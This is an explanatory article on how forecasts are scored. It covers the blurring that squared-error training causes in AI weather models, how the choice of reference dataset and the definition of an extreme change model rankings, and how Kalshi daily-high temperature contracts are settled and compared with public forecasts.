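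The main 25-mile event did not change, so researchers can still compare its calibration before and after March 2026. The intensity groups need a different test that uses only cases where severe weather occurred. The Storm Prediction Center says its intensity targets apply over many events and are unlikely to match any single event.

The risk categories, from "marginal" to "high", combine probability with intensity. A 30% tornado probability can now mean level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the intensity group. A scorer therefore has to separate the two before scoring these categories as probabilities of a tornado.

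### Why AI weather models blur storms

An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a penalty for differences between its predictions and what happened. Most of the first global models used mean squared error as the loss, so the double penalty affected the forecasts themselves as well as their scores.

Suppose a storm is certain to hit cell 4, 5 or 6, with equal probability. A model that puts the whole storm in cell 5 has a total squared error of 0 one time in three and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.33. A model that predicts no storm has an error of 1. Putting a third of a storm in each cell gives the lowest average error, (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 0.67.

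A probability of one-third in each cell is exactly right, but a weather map that averages the three possibilities shows a weak, wide storm that will not occur. If winds are 30 metres per second in the storm and 6 elsewhere, the averaged map shows 14 in all three cells. A user looking for winds above 25 would find none, although one of the cells is certain to have them.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general result. Let the real weather vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the real weather. The expected squared error is

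σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has only 60% of the real variability. If the correlation is below 0.5, a full-strength forecast scores worse than one with no variation at all, just as the storm in cell 4 scored worse than no storm.

Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, so a model trained this way weakens them most, and weakens them more the further ahead it forecasts. Subich and colleagues checked this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. For temperature patterns about 400 km from peak to peak, the strength of the predicted patterns closely followed their correlation with the real ones, as the formula requires.

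Blurring also complicates comparisons between models. A model may get a lower squared error because it predicts the weather better, or only because it smooths the unpredictable parts more effectively. GraphCast's developers compared models after applying the best possible blurring to each one's forecasts, and found that smoothing alone did not explain their model's advantage.

### Changing the training loss

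Subich and colleagues separated the two faults that squared error mixes together. They split each weather map into patterns of different wavelengths, from thousands of kilometres down to tens, and compared the forecast with the real map at each wavelength. One part of the error comes from patterns that are too strong or too weak, and the rest from patterns in the wrong place. In the notation above, where the real patterns have strength 1, the ordinary squared error is

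(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The second term penalizes misplacement, and a model can shrink it by lowering σ. The new loss replaces the σ in that term with the larger of σ² and 1. Weakening the forecast then no longer reduces this penalty, and the loss is lowest when the forecast's strength matches the real strength, whatever the correlation.

| Forecast strength, with correlation 0.6 | Ordinary squared error | New loss |
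|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (realistic) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.29 |

They then retrained an existing version of GraphCast, with cells a quarter of a degree wide, on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch.

The headline result is that retraining improved the model's effective resolution, the shortest wavelength at which its weather patterns have realistic strength, from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures use different criteria. In the original model's five-day forecasts, patterns shorter than 1,250 km had lost at least a quarter of their energy, a cutoff that Subich and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The retrained model had no clear loss like this, so the 160 km figure is the wavelength below which its longer forecasts had too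 much energy. The improvement is large, but its exact size depends on how effective resolution is defined.

Forecasts of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones are a more practical test because position and strength are scored separately. For forecasts started between June 20 and September 19, 2022, the two models had equivalent errors in position. The original model made the storms too weak, especially further ahead, while the retrained model kept them about as strong as in the weather-centre data used for training, which also understate the strength of cyclones. Five days before one observation of Hurricane Ian, both models placed the storm within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm. The retrained model also predicted more realistic extremes of surface wind at weather stations, while extremes of temperature were already realistic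 in the original.

A model could produce realistic-looking detail by adding noise unrelated to the weather. To test for this, Subich and colleagues treated nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, as an ensemble and scored the whole range of forecasts against the outcome. The retrained model scored better, and the error of the ensemble's average hardly changed, so the added variation was useful. A version retrained only on single six-hour steps did add too much noise, and its longer forecasts were less accurate.

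At a correlation of 0.6, sharpening a blurred forecast to full strength raises its squared error from 0.64 to 0.80. A weather service that ranked models only by squared error would therefore prefer the model with blurred forecasts, even if it needed to know how strong a hurricane would be.

Other researchers have tried different losses. NeuralGCM, a 2024 model that combines physics with machine learning, applies squared error only to smoothed maps and adds a separate penalty to keep small patterns at the right strength. In 2022 Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff built neighbourhood methods into the loss for thunderstorm forecasts, so that training penalised near misses less. In 2025 Chakraborty and colleagues published a loss for turbulent flows that compares the strength of patterns at each scale but ignores their position. Subich and colleagues expect that adding position would make such models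 more robust.

A more common approach is to produce many possible forecasts instead of one. GenCast, for example, starts from random noise and generates a different plausible future each time. Subich and colleagues argue that a good range of forecasts and a realistic individual forecast are separate goals. They cite an ensemble of 29 separately trained AI models that was well calibrated as a group even though each forecast was too smooth. The ensemble could give the right probability for an event like "wind above 25 metres per second" even if none of its maps showed a realistic storm.

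## AI weather models and the record they are graded against

Training and scoring a global AI weather model require complete maps of the atmosphere, every few hours for decades. Instruments alone cannot supply these maps, because weather stations are far apart in deserts and almost absent at sea, and satellites measure radiation rather than wind or air temperature. Meteorologists fill the gaps with a weather model, so the record of what happened is partly a model's output.

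### What a reanalysis is

A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a single version of a forecasting model. AI developers most often use ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It covers every hour since 1940 on a grid with cells about 30 km wide. ECMWF builds it in 12-hour windows (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023, *WeatherBench 2*). A forecast from the previous window gives a first estimate of the weather in the next one. ECMWF combines this estimate with observations to get an analysis, its best guess of the state of the atmosphere, and then starts the forecast for the following window from that analysis.

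Where observations are dense, they largely determine the value ERA5 gives for a place. Elsewhere, the value depends more on ERA5's weather model. This is a version of the model that ECMWF used for its daily forecasts in 2016.

Developers train models on ERA5 because it is complete and consistent, and they usually test on later years of it for the same reasons. A model trained this way learns to predict what ERA5 will show. If ERA5 records a valley as two degrees too warm, the model learns that error and isn't penalized for repeating it, while a model that predicts the valley's true temperature is scored as two degrees off.

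ERA5 represents large pressure patterns and upper-air winds well, but surface weather depends on hills and coastlines too small for its grid. Rain is a particular problem, and Rasp and colleagues call their own rain scores a placeholder until they have better data. AI models can also help find faults in the record they were trained on, as in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026).

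ERA5 also uses later observations than ECMWF's daily forecasts do. Its analysis for midnight UTC includes observations made up to nine hours afterward, compared with three hours for the daily forecasts. AI forecasts that start from ERA5 therefore use information that no forecaster had at the time, which can change GraphCast's error by up to 5%.

### Three candidate records

WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark built by researchers at Google and ECMWF, grades most AI models against ERA5. But it grades ECMWF's physics-based forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that those forecasts start from. ERA5 and the operational analysis differ, so if the physics-based forecasts were graded against ERA5, they would already have an error at hour zero, while an AI model that starts from ERA5 would have none.

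Grading each model against its own record removes one unfairness, but it also means that competing models are scored on different events. If two models both forecast 31°C for the same place and hour but their records differ by a degree, one may be exactly right while the other is a degree off.

| Record | What it registers | Which forecasts it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reanalysis (ERA5) | The average over a cell about 30 km wide, reconstructed with a 2016 model and some hindsight | Models trained on ERA5 |
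| Starting analysis (for ECMWF, its operational analysis) | The average over a cell about 9 km wide, estimated with the current model | Models that start from it, and AI models trained on it |
| Station or gauge | An instrument's reading at one point | Models adjusted to station readings |

*Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a study of Storm Ciarán, describes the operational analysis as probably closer to the truth than ERA5 and likely to contain smaller and stronger weather features. However, the analysis comes from the physics-based model's system, so it may share some of that model's errors. Weather station readings are a more independent check, although the operational analysis and ERA5 both already use many of them.

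*Xaurora* (2026), which presents a new AI model, still uses two records, grading operational systems against ECMWF's analysis and the others against ERA5. It notes that the operational systems score worse against ERA5, especially at short lead times, where the difference between the two analyses is large compared with the forecast error.

### The same forecasts against two analyses

The ranking can reverse even for everyday temperatures. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold and so covers the whole range of a forecast. A lower score is better.

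All four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature when scored against ERA5. Three of them scored 43–61% worse than the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's analysis at two days ahead, while the fourth, Google's WeatherNext 2, scored 31% better. Those three had trained only on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. WeatherNext 2 had further training on ECMWF's analysis and started its forecasts from that analysis. Training data is the most likely explanation for the reversal, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the models also differ in design.

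Wessel and colleagues found a similar pattern at a finer resolution. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 25% when scored against ECMWF's analysis, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, improved on it by 17%. Both improvements were much smaller against ERA5. The models were well calibrated against the analysis but looked overconfident against ERA5. Over mountains, ECMWF's analysis has temperature detail that ERA5 smooths out, so scoring against ERA5 counted the detail these models had learned as error.

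AI weather models can outscore conventional forecasts even when the record used for grading does not favour them, provided they have been trained on it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) compared operational versions of GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, grading all three against ECMWF's analysis. GraphCast, which had extra training on that analysis, did best for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time.

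### Against weather stations

*MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon with readings from 458 Indian stations. The models' average errors were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Most models had their smallest errors against ERA5, but Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on a mixture of sources, came closest to HRES. A developer who reports only errors against ERA5 therefore overstates how closely the forecasts will match thermometer readings in India.

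AI models' larger errors at a single point don't necessarily change how they rank against physics-based models, which also do worse there. For wind, though, physics-based models sometimes rank higher. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its AI ensemble, AIFS, at weather stations in three regions. At every lead time, the physics-based ensemble gave better wind forecasts at substantially more stations than AIFS did.

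*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that a newer model did better in a near-real-time test from July 1 to August 11, 2026. Measured against weather stations, the model's wind forecasts were 5% better than its competitors', and its temperature errors were substantially smaller than those of AIFS. Measured against rain gauges, WeatherNext 3 was much more accurate than AIFS, which was more accurate than both WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble. The test covered only six weeks of one summer, but it used forecasts made under working conditions.

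WeatherNext 3 also addresses the mismatch by providing separate outputs for the analysis and for station readings, and more than one for rain. A user can choose the output that matches the record.

### A cell average is not a point reading

Suppose a grid cell contains a town and a ridge. On a hot afternoon, the cell's average temperature is 34°C, but it is 36°C in the town and 32°C on the ridge. A forecast of 34°C is exactly right for the cell but two degrees too low at the town's thermometer. Meteorologists call this difference representativeness error. Even a perfect thermometer records a different event from the one the model forecasts. The problem is usually worse for showers.

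Scorers can correct for this by changing either the forecast or the score, and the following example shows both. The event is a temperature of at least 35°C. The cell average has a 20% chance of 36°C and an 80% chance of 34°C, and the model forecasts exactly those probabilities. On any day, a quarter of the points in the cell are two degrees warmer than the average, half are equal to it, and a quarter are two degrees cooler. The thermometer stands at a random point.

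When the average is 36°C, the thermometer reaches 35°C in 75% of cases. When it is 34°C, it does so in 25% of cases. The chance at the thermometer is therefore

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%

The model's forecast of 20% is perfect for the cell, but at the thermometer it looks 15 percentage points too low.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, change the forecast by adding the spread of points within a cell to the ensemble before scoring it. In the example, this raises the forecast from 20% to 35% and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.2500 to 0.2275, the lowest that any forecast of the thermometer reading could achieve.

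Ferro leaves the forecast alone and changes the score. The thermometer misses 25% of the cell's hot days and shows heat on 25% of its other days, so both error rates are 0.25. Under the corrected Brier score explained earlier, a 20% forecast gets 0.94 if the thermometer reaches 35°C and −0.26 if it doesn't. A negative score makes no sense for a single day, but the average does:

0.35 × 0.94 + 0.65 × (−0.26) = 0.16

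This is the score the forecast would get against the true cell average.

| Forecast | Expected score at the thermometer | Expected score with Ferro's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |
| 35% | 0.2275 | 0.1825 |

The 35% forecast scores better against the thermometer reading, and the 20% forecast scores better after Ferro's correction. Both results are right, because the first score is for forecasts of the point and the second is for forecasts of the cell. A scorer has to decide whether the user needs a forecast of the point or the cell before choosing a correction.

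Adding spread assumes that the scorer knows how much the weather varies within a cell, and that the station resembles a random point in it. If a city station is always warmer than its surroundings, the scorer should shift the forecast instead of adding spread. The right amount of spread also depends on each model's cell size, because a 9-km cell leaves out less local variation than a 30-km one. Ferro's correction requires known error rates that do not depend on the forecast once the true outcome is fixed. This condition holds here only because the cell has two possible temperatures.

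Wessel and colleagues applied the extended form of Ferro's correction to the differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis. They first treated ERA5 as the truth and the analysis as a faulty record of it, then did the reverse. Both times, the AI models forecast heat extremes better than the physics-based ensemble. This is useful evidence, but the method treats differences between the datasets as random within each month and forecast range, and some are systematic, since ECMWF's analysis is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics.

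### What counts as extreme

Researchers define extreme weather as a value above a fixed limit, above a local percentile or beyond the previous record. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) uses a fixed limit, counting wind of 10.8 metres per second or more as high. A fixed limit suits a crane operator who has to stop work at a certain wind speed. But exposed coastal stations pass it much more often than sheltered ones, so they influence the result more. A percentile, such as the hottest 1% of July afternoons at each place, gives different climates more equal weight, although the hottest 1% in a mild place may not harm anyone.

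"Record" can be defined in several ways. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues began the main dispute about AI and extremes with *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), defines a heat record as a temperature above the highest ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. They counted 162,751 such records over land in 2020, but 90,471 when they replaced the calendar month with a moving 31-day window. The threshold isn't updated after a new record, so a week-long heatwave can break the same record many times.

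Wessel and colleagues set a separate record for each hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can break a record without being as hot as a normal afternoon. They counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022. The year and the land area also differed, so the definition accounts for only part of the increase.

Another mismatch arises when the threshold comes from one dataset and the new value from another. ECMWF's analysis has too short a consistent history to supply its own records, so researchers compare its values with ERA5's records. Zhang and colleagues found 53,345 wind records for 2020 in ERA5 but 338,235 in ECMWF's analysis. The analysis has about six times as many because it has finer detail and therefore stronger local winds, which can exceed the old ERA5 maximum on days that were not unusual.

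ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis agree less as the event becomes rarer. Wessel and colleagues found that 65% of the cases above the local 90th percentile in ERA5 were also above it in ECMWF's analysis, but only 51% of the record-breaking cases in ERA5 were also records in the analysis. Of the cases above the 90th percentile in the analysis, 75% were also above it in ERA5, while only 40% of the analysis's records were also records in ERA5. Most records are broken by a small margin, so a half-degree difference between the datasets is enough to add or remove one.

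Results also differ with the definition of an extreme. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the finding about records with a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, in which AI models did marginally better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. But the definition cannot be the whole explanation, and the scoring method matters at least as much. In Wessel and colleagues' test against ECMWF's analysis, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble by almost the same margin at the 90th percentile (23%) as for records (24%).

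### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all days of 2020, but HRES was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The further a heat record exceeded the old maximum, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with weather beyond their training data.

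In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues graded the AI models against ERA5 but graded HRES against its own analysis. They also graded HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES again performed better, so the difference in records cannot be the only reason for its advantage.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. An error averaged only over days when a record was broken includes no false alarms, so it favours models that often forecast extremes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. It can reverse the ranking of two forecasts even when they contain identical information.

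Suppose temperature varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 5°C. The first forecast has the same variability and a correlation of 0.9 with the real temperature. The second is the first with every departure from normal multiplied by 0.9, the adjustment that gives the smallest squared error over all days. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution, the typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are:

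| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Average forecast when it is 15°C above normal | Typical error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 2.24°C | 13.5°C above normal | 2.65°C |
| Weakened | 2.18°C | 12.15°C above normal | 3.46°C |

The weakened forecast is more accurate overall but less accurate on extreme days, and it underpredicts by more as days get hotter. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it appears even though nothing limits what the model can predict. AI models trained on squared error weaken their forecasts this way, so their errors on record days are poor evidence that they fail to extrapolate.

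Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and added other tests. In one, they shifted the forecasts up or down before counting predicted records, which should offset much of the weakening, and then compared missed records with false alarms. HRES still did better than GraphCast. This result supports their conclusion better than the error on record days does, although the main version of the test again graded each model against its own record of the weather.

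Zhang then joined Biegert and others to compare scoring methods on forecasts for 2022, with ECMWF's analysis as the record for every model. Across lead times of one to ten days, the forecasts of heat records came out as follows:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
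| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES again beat the AI models when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days when a record fell. The AI models did better at longer lead times under a squared error that covers every day but counts only the part beyond the old record. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than leave them closed in a heatwave would need the opposite weighting.

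The researchers also measured separately how well each model distinguished extreme days from other days and how closely its numbers matched the outcomes. HRES, GraphCast and Aurora distinguished extreme days similarly well. Most of the difference between them came from how closely their numbers matched the outcomes, which statistical adjustment can often improve. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted all models in the same way before scoring them, mainly against ERA5. After this adjustment, the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

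Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring the same forecasts of the same cases against two datasets. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with either dataset, so the original finding about wind is more robust than the one about temperature.

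### Newer models that forecast probabilities

All these models give a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that give probabilities to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same past weather. The 2026 tests mostly contradict this for temperature. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ECMWF's analysis, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

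The ranking by Brier score for heat records still depended on the dataset:

| Record | Lead time | WeatherNext 2 compared with the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's analysis | 72 hours | 24% better |
| ERA5 | 72 hours | Worse |
| ERA5 | 84 hours | Better |
| 5,778 stations | 72 hours | 10% better |
| 5,778 stations | 84 hours | 19% better |

WeatherNext 2 gave high probabilities to many heat records that appear only in ECMWF's analysis. Those forecasts counted as successes when scored against the analysis and as false alarms against ERA5. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, beating the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 and losing to it against the analysis.

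The station results are the best evidence that the AI advantage is real, because neither AI model was trained on the station dataset and each station's threshold came from its own history. They also suggest that scoring against the analysis exaggerates the advantage, at least at 72 hours. Even WeatherNext 2 missed many extremes at stations, and about half of the station records were hotter than any of its ensemble members predicted.

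The four AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues also beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records two days ahead when ERA5 was the reference, scoring 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. The score covered only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, but included every day. For wind, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based one, and GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

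About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from days when no record was set. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better on record days. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but someone who reads that a model is "better at forecasting record heat" probably expects better warnings of record heat.

The advantage seemed to grow for heat far beyond the old record, but the most extreme group had only 28 cases, some probably from the same heatwave. The thresholds also came from ERA5, which may have disadvantaged the physics-based ensemble because its model has a slightly different climate. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend that future tests separately name the dataset used to set the old record, the one used to determine whether it was broken, and the one used to measure the forecast's error.

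## Bets on a city's highest temperature

Kalshi is an American exchange for contracts on future events. On February 4, 2025, people could use it to bet that the highest temperature in New York City that day would be 46 or 47°F. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price works as a probability forecast. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain by buying at any price below 60 cents or selling at any price above it.

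Traders, like forecasters under a proper scoring rule, do best by predicting the number the exchange will use, even if it isn't what people in New York would call the day's high.

### One contract, from question to payment

Kalshi's market *Highest temperature in NYC today?* (2025) was settled using one weather station, although its title refers to the whole city. The contract for "46° to 47°" would pay if the National Weather Service's Daily Climate Report gave a high in that range for Central Park. Five other contracts covered the remaining temperatures, and only one of the six could pay. Before trading closed, the market's probability for 46–47°F was 99%.

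No reported high can fall in the gap between one range and the next, because the report gives whole degrees. A high of 47.4°F becomes 47 and one of 47.6°F becomes 48, so a contract on 46 to 47°F covers temperatures from about 45.5 to 47.5°F. Under Kalshi's *NHIGH*, the legal terms for New York highs, both ends of a range count as a "yes". A contract on "greater than 56 degrees" does not pay at exactly 56.

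Trading ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the day itself. Kalshi normally takes the high from the report at 7:00 or 8:00 the next morning and pays the winners. It waits until 11 a.m. if the final report gives a lower high than an earlier one, or if the high disagrees with the six-hour or 24-hour highs in the station's METARs, the routine coded reports that weather stations send for aviation. Kalshi's help page *Weather Markets* gives the example of March 17, 2025, when the report showed 59°F and the exchange settled on that number.

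Kalshi ignores later revisions, although the Weather Service calls the figures "preliminary". Suppose that at 8 a.m. the report shows a high of 47°F, and Kalshi pays the holders of the 46–47°F contract. A week later the Weather Service finds an error and changes the high to 48°F. A researcher who scores the old prices against the corrected archive will count that contract as a "no", even though it paid out. If its price was 99 cents, its Brier score rises from 0.0001 to 0.98.

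The contract defines its event as a number in a particular report at a particular hour, so the criterion event and the recorded event are almost identical. Both can still differ from the event a buyer has in mind. In *Trading climate & weather event contracts*, Robinhood, a broker that sells such contracts, warns customers against "confusing experience with measurement".

Two contracts with nearly the same title can refer to different events because they use different weather stations and publishers. Robinhood's *NYC Daily Temperature High February 10 2026* (2026) used the Weather Service's report for Central Park. Robinhood's *New York City Daily Temperature High February 13 2026* (2026) used the figure that Weather Underground, a commercial website, gave for LaGuardia Airport.

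### A summer day that starts at 1:00 a.m.

The Weather Service's climate reports use local standard time all year. In winter, the day they cover runs from midnight to midnight. During daylight saving time, when clocks are an hour ahead, it runs from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next morning.

Suppose a cold front crosses New York early on a Tuesday in May. The temperature is 66°F at 12:30 a.m. and 61°F at 1:00 a.m., and it stays below 58°F all afternoon. Tuesday's high is 66°F if the day starts at midnight, but the report counts that reading toward Monday and lists Tuesday's high as 61°F. A trader who saw the 12:30 reading and bought "66° to 67°" would lose.

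The New York contract also stops trading at 11:59 p.m. local time, but in summer the day covered by the report ends an hour later. Warm air that arrives at 12:40 a.m. can still change the winning range, even though nobody can trade on it.

### How 87°F becomes 88°F

Traders follow the temperature during the day on live displays, which can differ from the climate report that decides the bet. *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values* (Patrick Brown, 2026), an article for customers of the broker Interactive Brokers, explains why. An automatic station takes a reading every 10 seconds, averages the readings over each minute, and then averages the one-minute values over five-minute periods. The highest five-minute average, rounded to a whole degree Fahrenheit, becomes the high in the climate report.

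The live viewer on the Weather Service's website gets its numbers by another route. The station rounds the temperature to a whole degree Fahrenheit, converts it to Celsius, rounds it again and sends it. The Weather Service converts it back to Fahrenheit and rounds it a third time. For 87°F the steps are

87°F → 30.6°C → 31°C → 87.8°F → 88°F

The same arithmetic gives the numbers for nearby temperatures:

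| At the station | In Celsius | Sent as | Shown in the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86°F | 30.0°C | 30°C | 86°F |
| 87°F | 30.6°C | 31°C | 88°F |
| 88°F | 31.1°C | 31°C | 88°F |
| 89°F | 31.7°C | 32°C | 90°F |
| 90°F | 32.2°C | 32°C | 90°F |
| 91°F | 32.8°C | 33°C | 91°F |
| 92°F | 33.3°C | 33°C | 91°F |

An 88 on the screen can therefore come from a temperature of 87 or 88, and a 91 can come from 91 or 92. Only one value in nine, such as 77, 86 or 95, can come from just one temperature. If one contract covers 86–87°F and the next covers 88–89°F, a trader who sees 88 in the viewer can't tell which is winning.

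Brown illustrates this with an invented day on which one sensor produces three different highs. The viewer shows 88°F, the climate report gives 87°F, and the highest hourly METAR is 86°F because the temperature peaked between two reports. The thermometer is working correctly, so a better one would not remove the disagreement.

Kalshi warns in its rules for June 8, 2026, reproduced on Solflare's *Highest temperature in NYC on Jun 8, 2026?* (2026), that preliminary figures may involve "rounding and conversion nuances". A trader commenting under Brown's article had lost money by following METARs on a contract that used Weather Underground's figure. The trader suggested that the contract's question should have been what high Weather Underground would report, which accurately states the criterion event.

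### The market against the public forecasts

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) tests whether prices on Kalshi predict the high temperature used to settle the bets better than public forecasts do. The data cover 7,590 city-days (one city on one day) across seven American cities, from January 2022 to August 12, 2026. The number of days varies by city, with 1,684 each for New York and Chicago but 585 for Los Angeles.

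Crosier turned each set of prices into a single temperature. Suppose contracts on 44–45, 46–47 and 48–49°F cost 20, 50 and 30 cents. Weighting the middle of each range by its price gives

0.20 × 44.5 + 0.50 × 46.5 + 0.30 × 48.5 = 46.7°F

Crosier compared this number with six public forecasts. The best was the National Blend of Models (NBM), which the Weather Service makes by combining many computer forecasts and correcting them statistically. The table compares their typical errors, calculated from squared errors as before.

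| Time | Market's error | NBM's error | Market's lead over NBM | Market's lead over all six combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. Eastern, the day before | 2.44°F | 2.70°F | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| 7 p.m. local time, the day before | 2.21°F | 2.45°F | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| The morning of the day itself | 1.88°F | 2.12°F | 11.4% | 3.0% |

The market opens at 10 a.m. the day before, so the first row shows its forecast after one hour of trading. For the last column, Crosier combined the six forecasts with weights that best fitted the earlier days in each city. The combined forecast is a much harder test, and the 3.0% lead in the bottom row is only weakly significant.

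The market beat the NBM in every city except Miami, where the weather varies little and the NBM's day-ahead error was only 1.6°F. The market's lead was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when a forecaster has to predict when cold fronts will arrive. These three cities account for more than half of the city-days.

Some prices are too unreliable to use. In the LaGuardia market of February 13, "greater than 39" cost 10 cents and "greater than 38" cost 2 cents, although any temperature above 39 is also above 38. One of the prices was probably left over from an earlier trade. Crosier therefore left out markets with too few quoted ranges, very wide gaps between buying and selling prices, or prices that added up to far more or less than $1. This removed 14% of the observations. Including them reduces the lead over the NBM to 8–9% and the lead over the combined forecasts to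 1.9%, 3.2% and 0.7%, the last of which is not statistically significant.

Crosier's test concerns the average temperature implied by the prices, so it doesn't show whether the prices are calibrated.

### Three kinds of daily high

The contract pays on the highest temperature of the whole day, including the night. Three of the six public forecasts, including the NBM, give only the daytime high. The two are the same on an ordinary day because the temperature peaks in the afternoon. But if a cold front passes in the morning, the day's high may come just after midnight. The high fell outside the daytime window on 4.6% of the days in Crosier's data.

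Crosier corrected for this by filling in the missing hours. LAMP, another of the public products, gives hourly forecasts that account for the latest station readings. Crosier took the highest of three numbers: the daytime forecast, LAMP's forecast for the remaining night hours, and, on the day itself, the highest temperature since local midnight. If the NBM predicts a daytime high of 44°F and LAMP predicts 52°F for 1 a.m., the completed forecast is 52°F.

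The other three products (LAMP and two computer models) don't give a daily high, so Crosier used the highest of their hourly temperatures, which is usually too low.

One is mathematical. Suppose the temperature at 3 p.m. will be either 78 or 82°F, with equal probability, and the same is true at 4 p.m., independently. The forecast for each hour is the average, 80°F, so the highest hourly forecast is also 80°F. But there is a 75% chance that at least one of the hours reaches 82°F, so the expected high is

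0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 78 = 81°F

The forecast is right for both hours but a degree too low for the day's highest temperature. This error arises whenever it is uncertain which hour will be warmest.

Timing lowers the number further, since the real peak often falls between full hours. The two computer models also forecast the average temperature over a grid cell instead of the temperature at the station. This mismatch is the representativeness error that also affects AI weather models. LAMP avoids it by forecasting the temperature at the station itself.

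LAMP's highs were 1–2°F too low, those of the American model HRRR were up to about 2°F too low, and those of ECMWF's model were 1–5°F too low, depending on the city. Crosier corrected each product's highs at each station by its average error there over the previous 365 days. Without this correction, the market would have appeared far more accurate than ECMWF's model, and much of the difference would have come from how Crosier calculated the model's high.

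### How much of the lead comes from the rules?

Traders know that the contract covers the night, while a forecaster predicting the daytime high is predicting a different temperature. The difference matters on 4.6% of days, which could be enough to explain a 10% lead because squared errors give large misses great weight.

Without a correction, the mismatch could have produced the market's whole lead over the NBM. At 11 a.m. the day before, the NBM's average squared error exceeds the market's by 2.70² − 2.44² = 1.34. For 4.6% of days to produce all of that difference, the difference on those days would have to average 1.34 / 0.046 = 29, as it would if the NBM typically missed by 6°F and the market by 2.6°F. An error of 6°F is quite possible when a cold front makes the afternoon much cooler than the previous midnight.

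The places with the largest leads don't help rule this out. Cold fronts are hard to time, which gives well-informed traders an advantage, but they also cause most of the daily highs that occur around midnight in cities such as Chicago.

Crosier provides better evidence by removing the days with an overnight high and finding the results unchanged, though the paper gives no separate figures for this test. If traders had been ahead mainly because they accounted for the night hours, removing those days would have shrunk their lead. The removal may even favour the public forecasts slightly, because on some of the remaining days traders allowed for an overnight high that never came.

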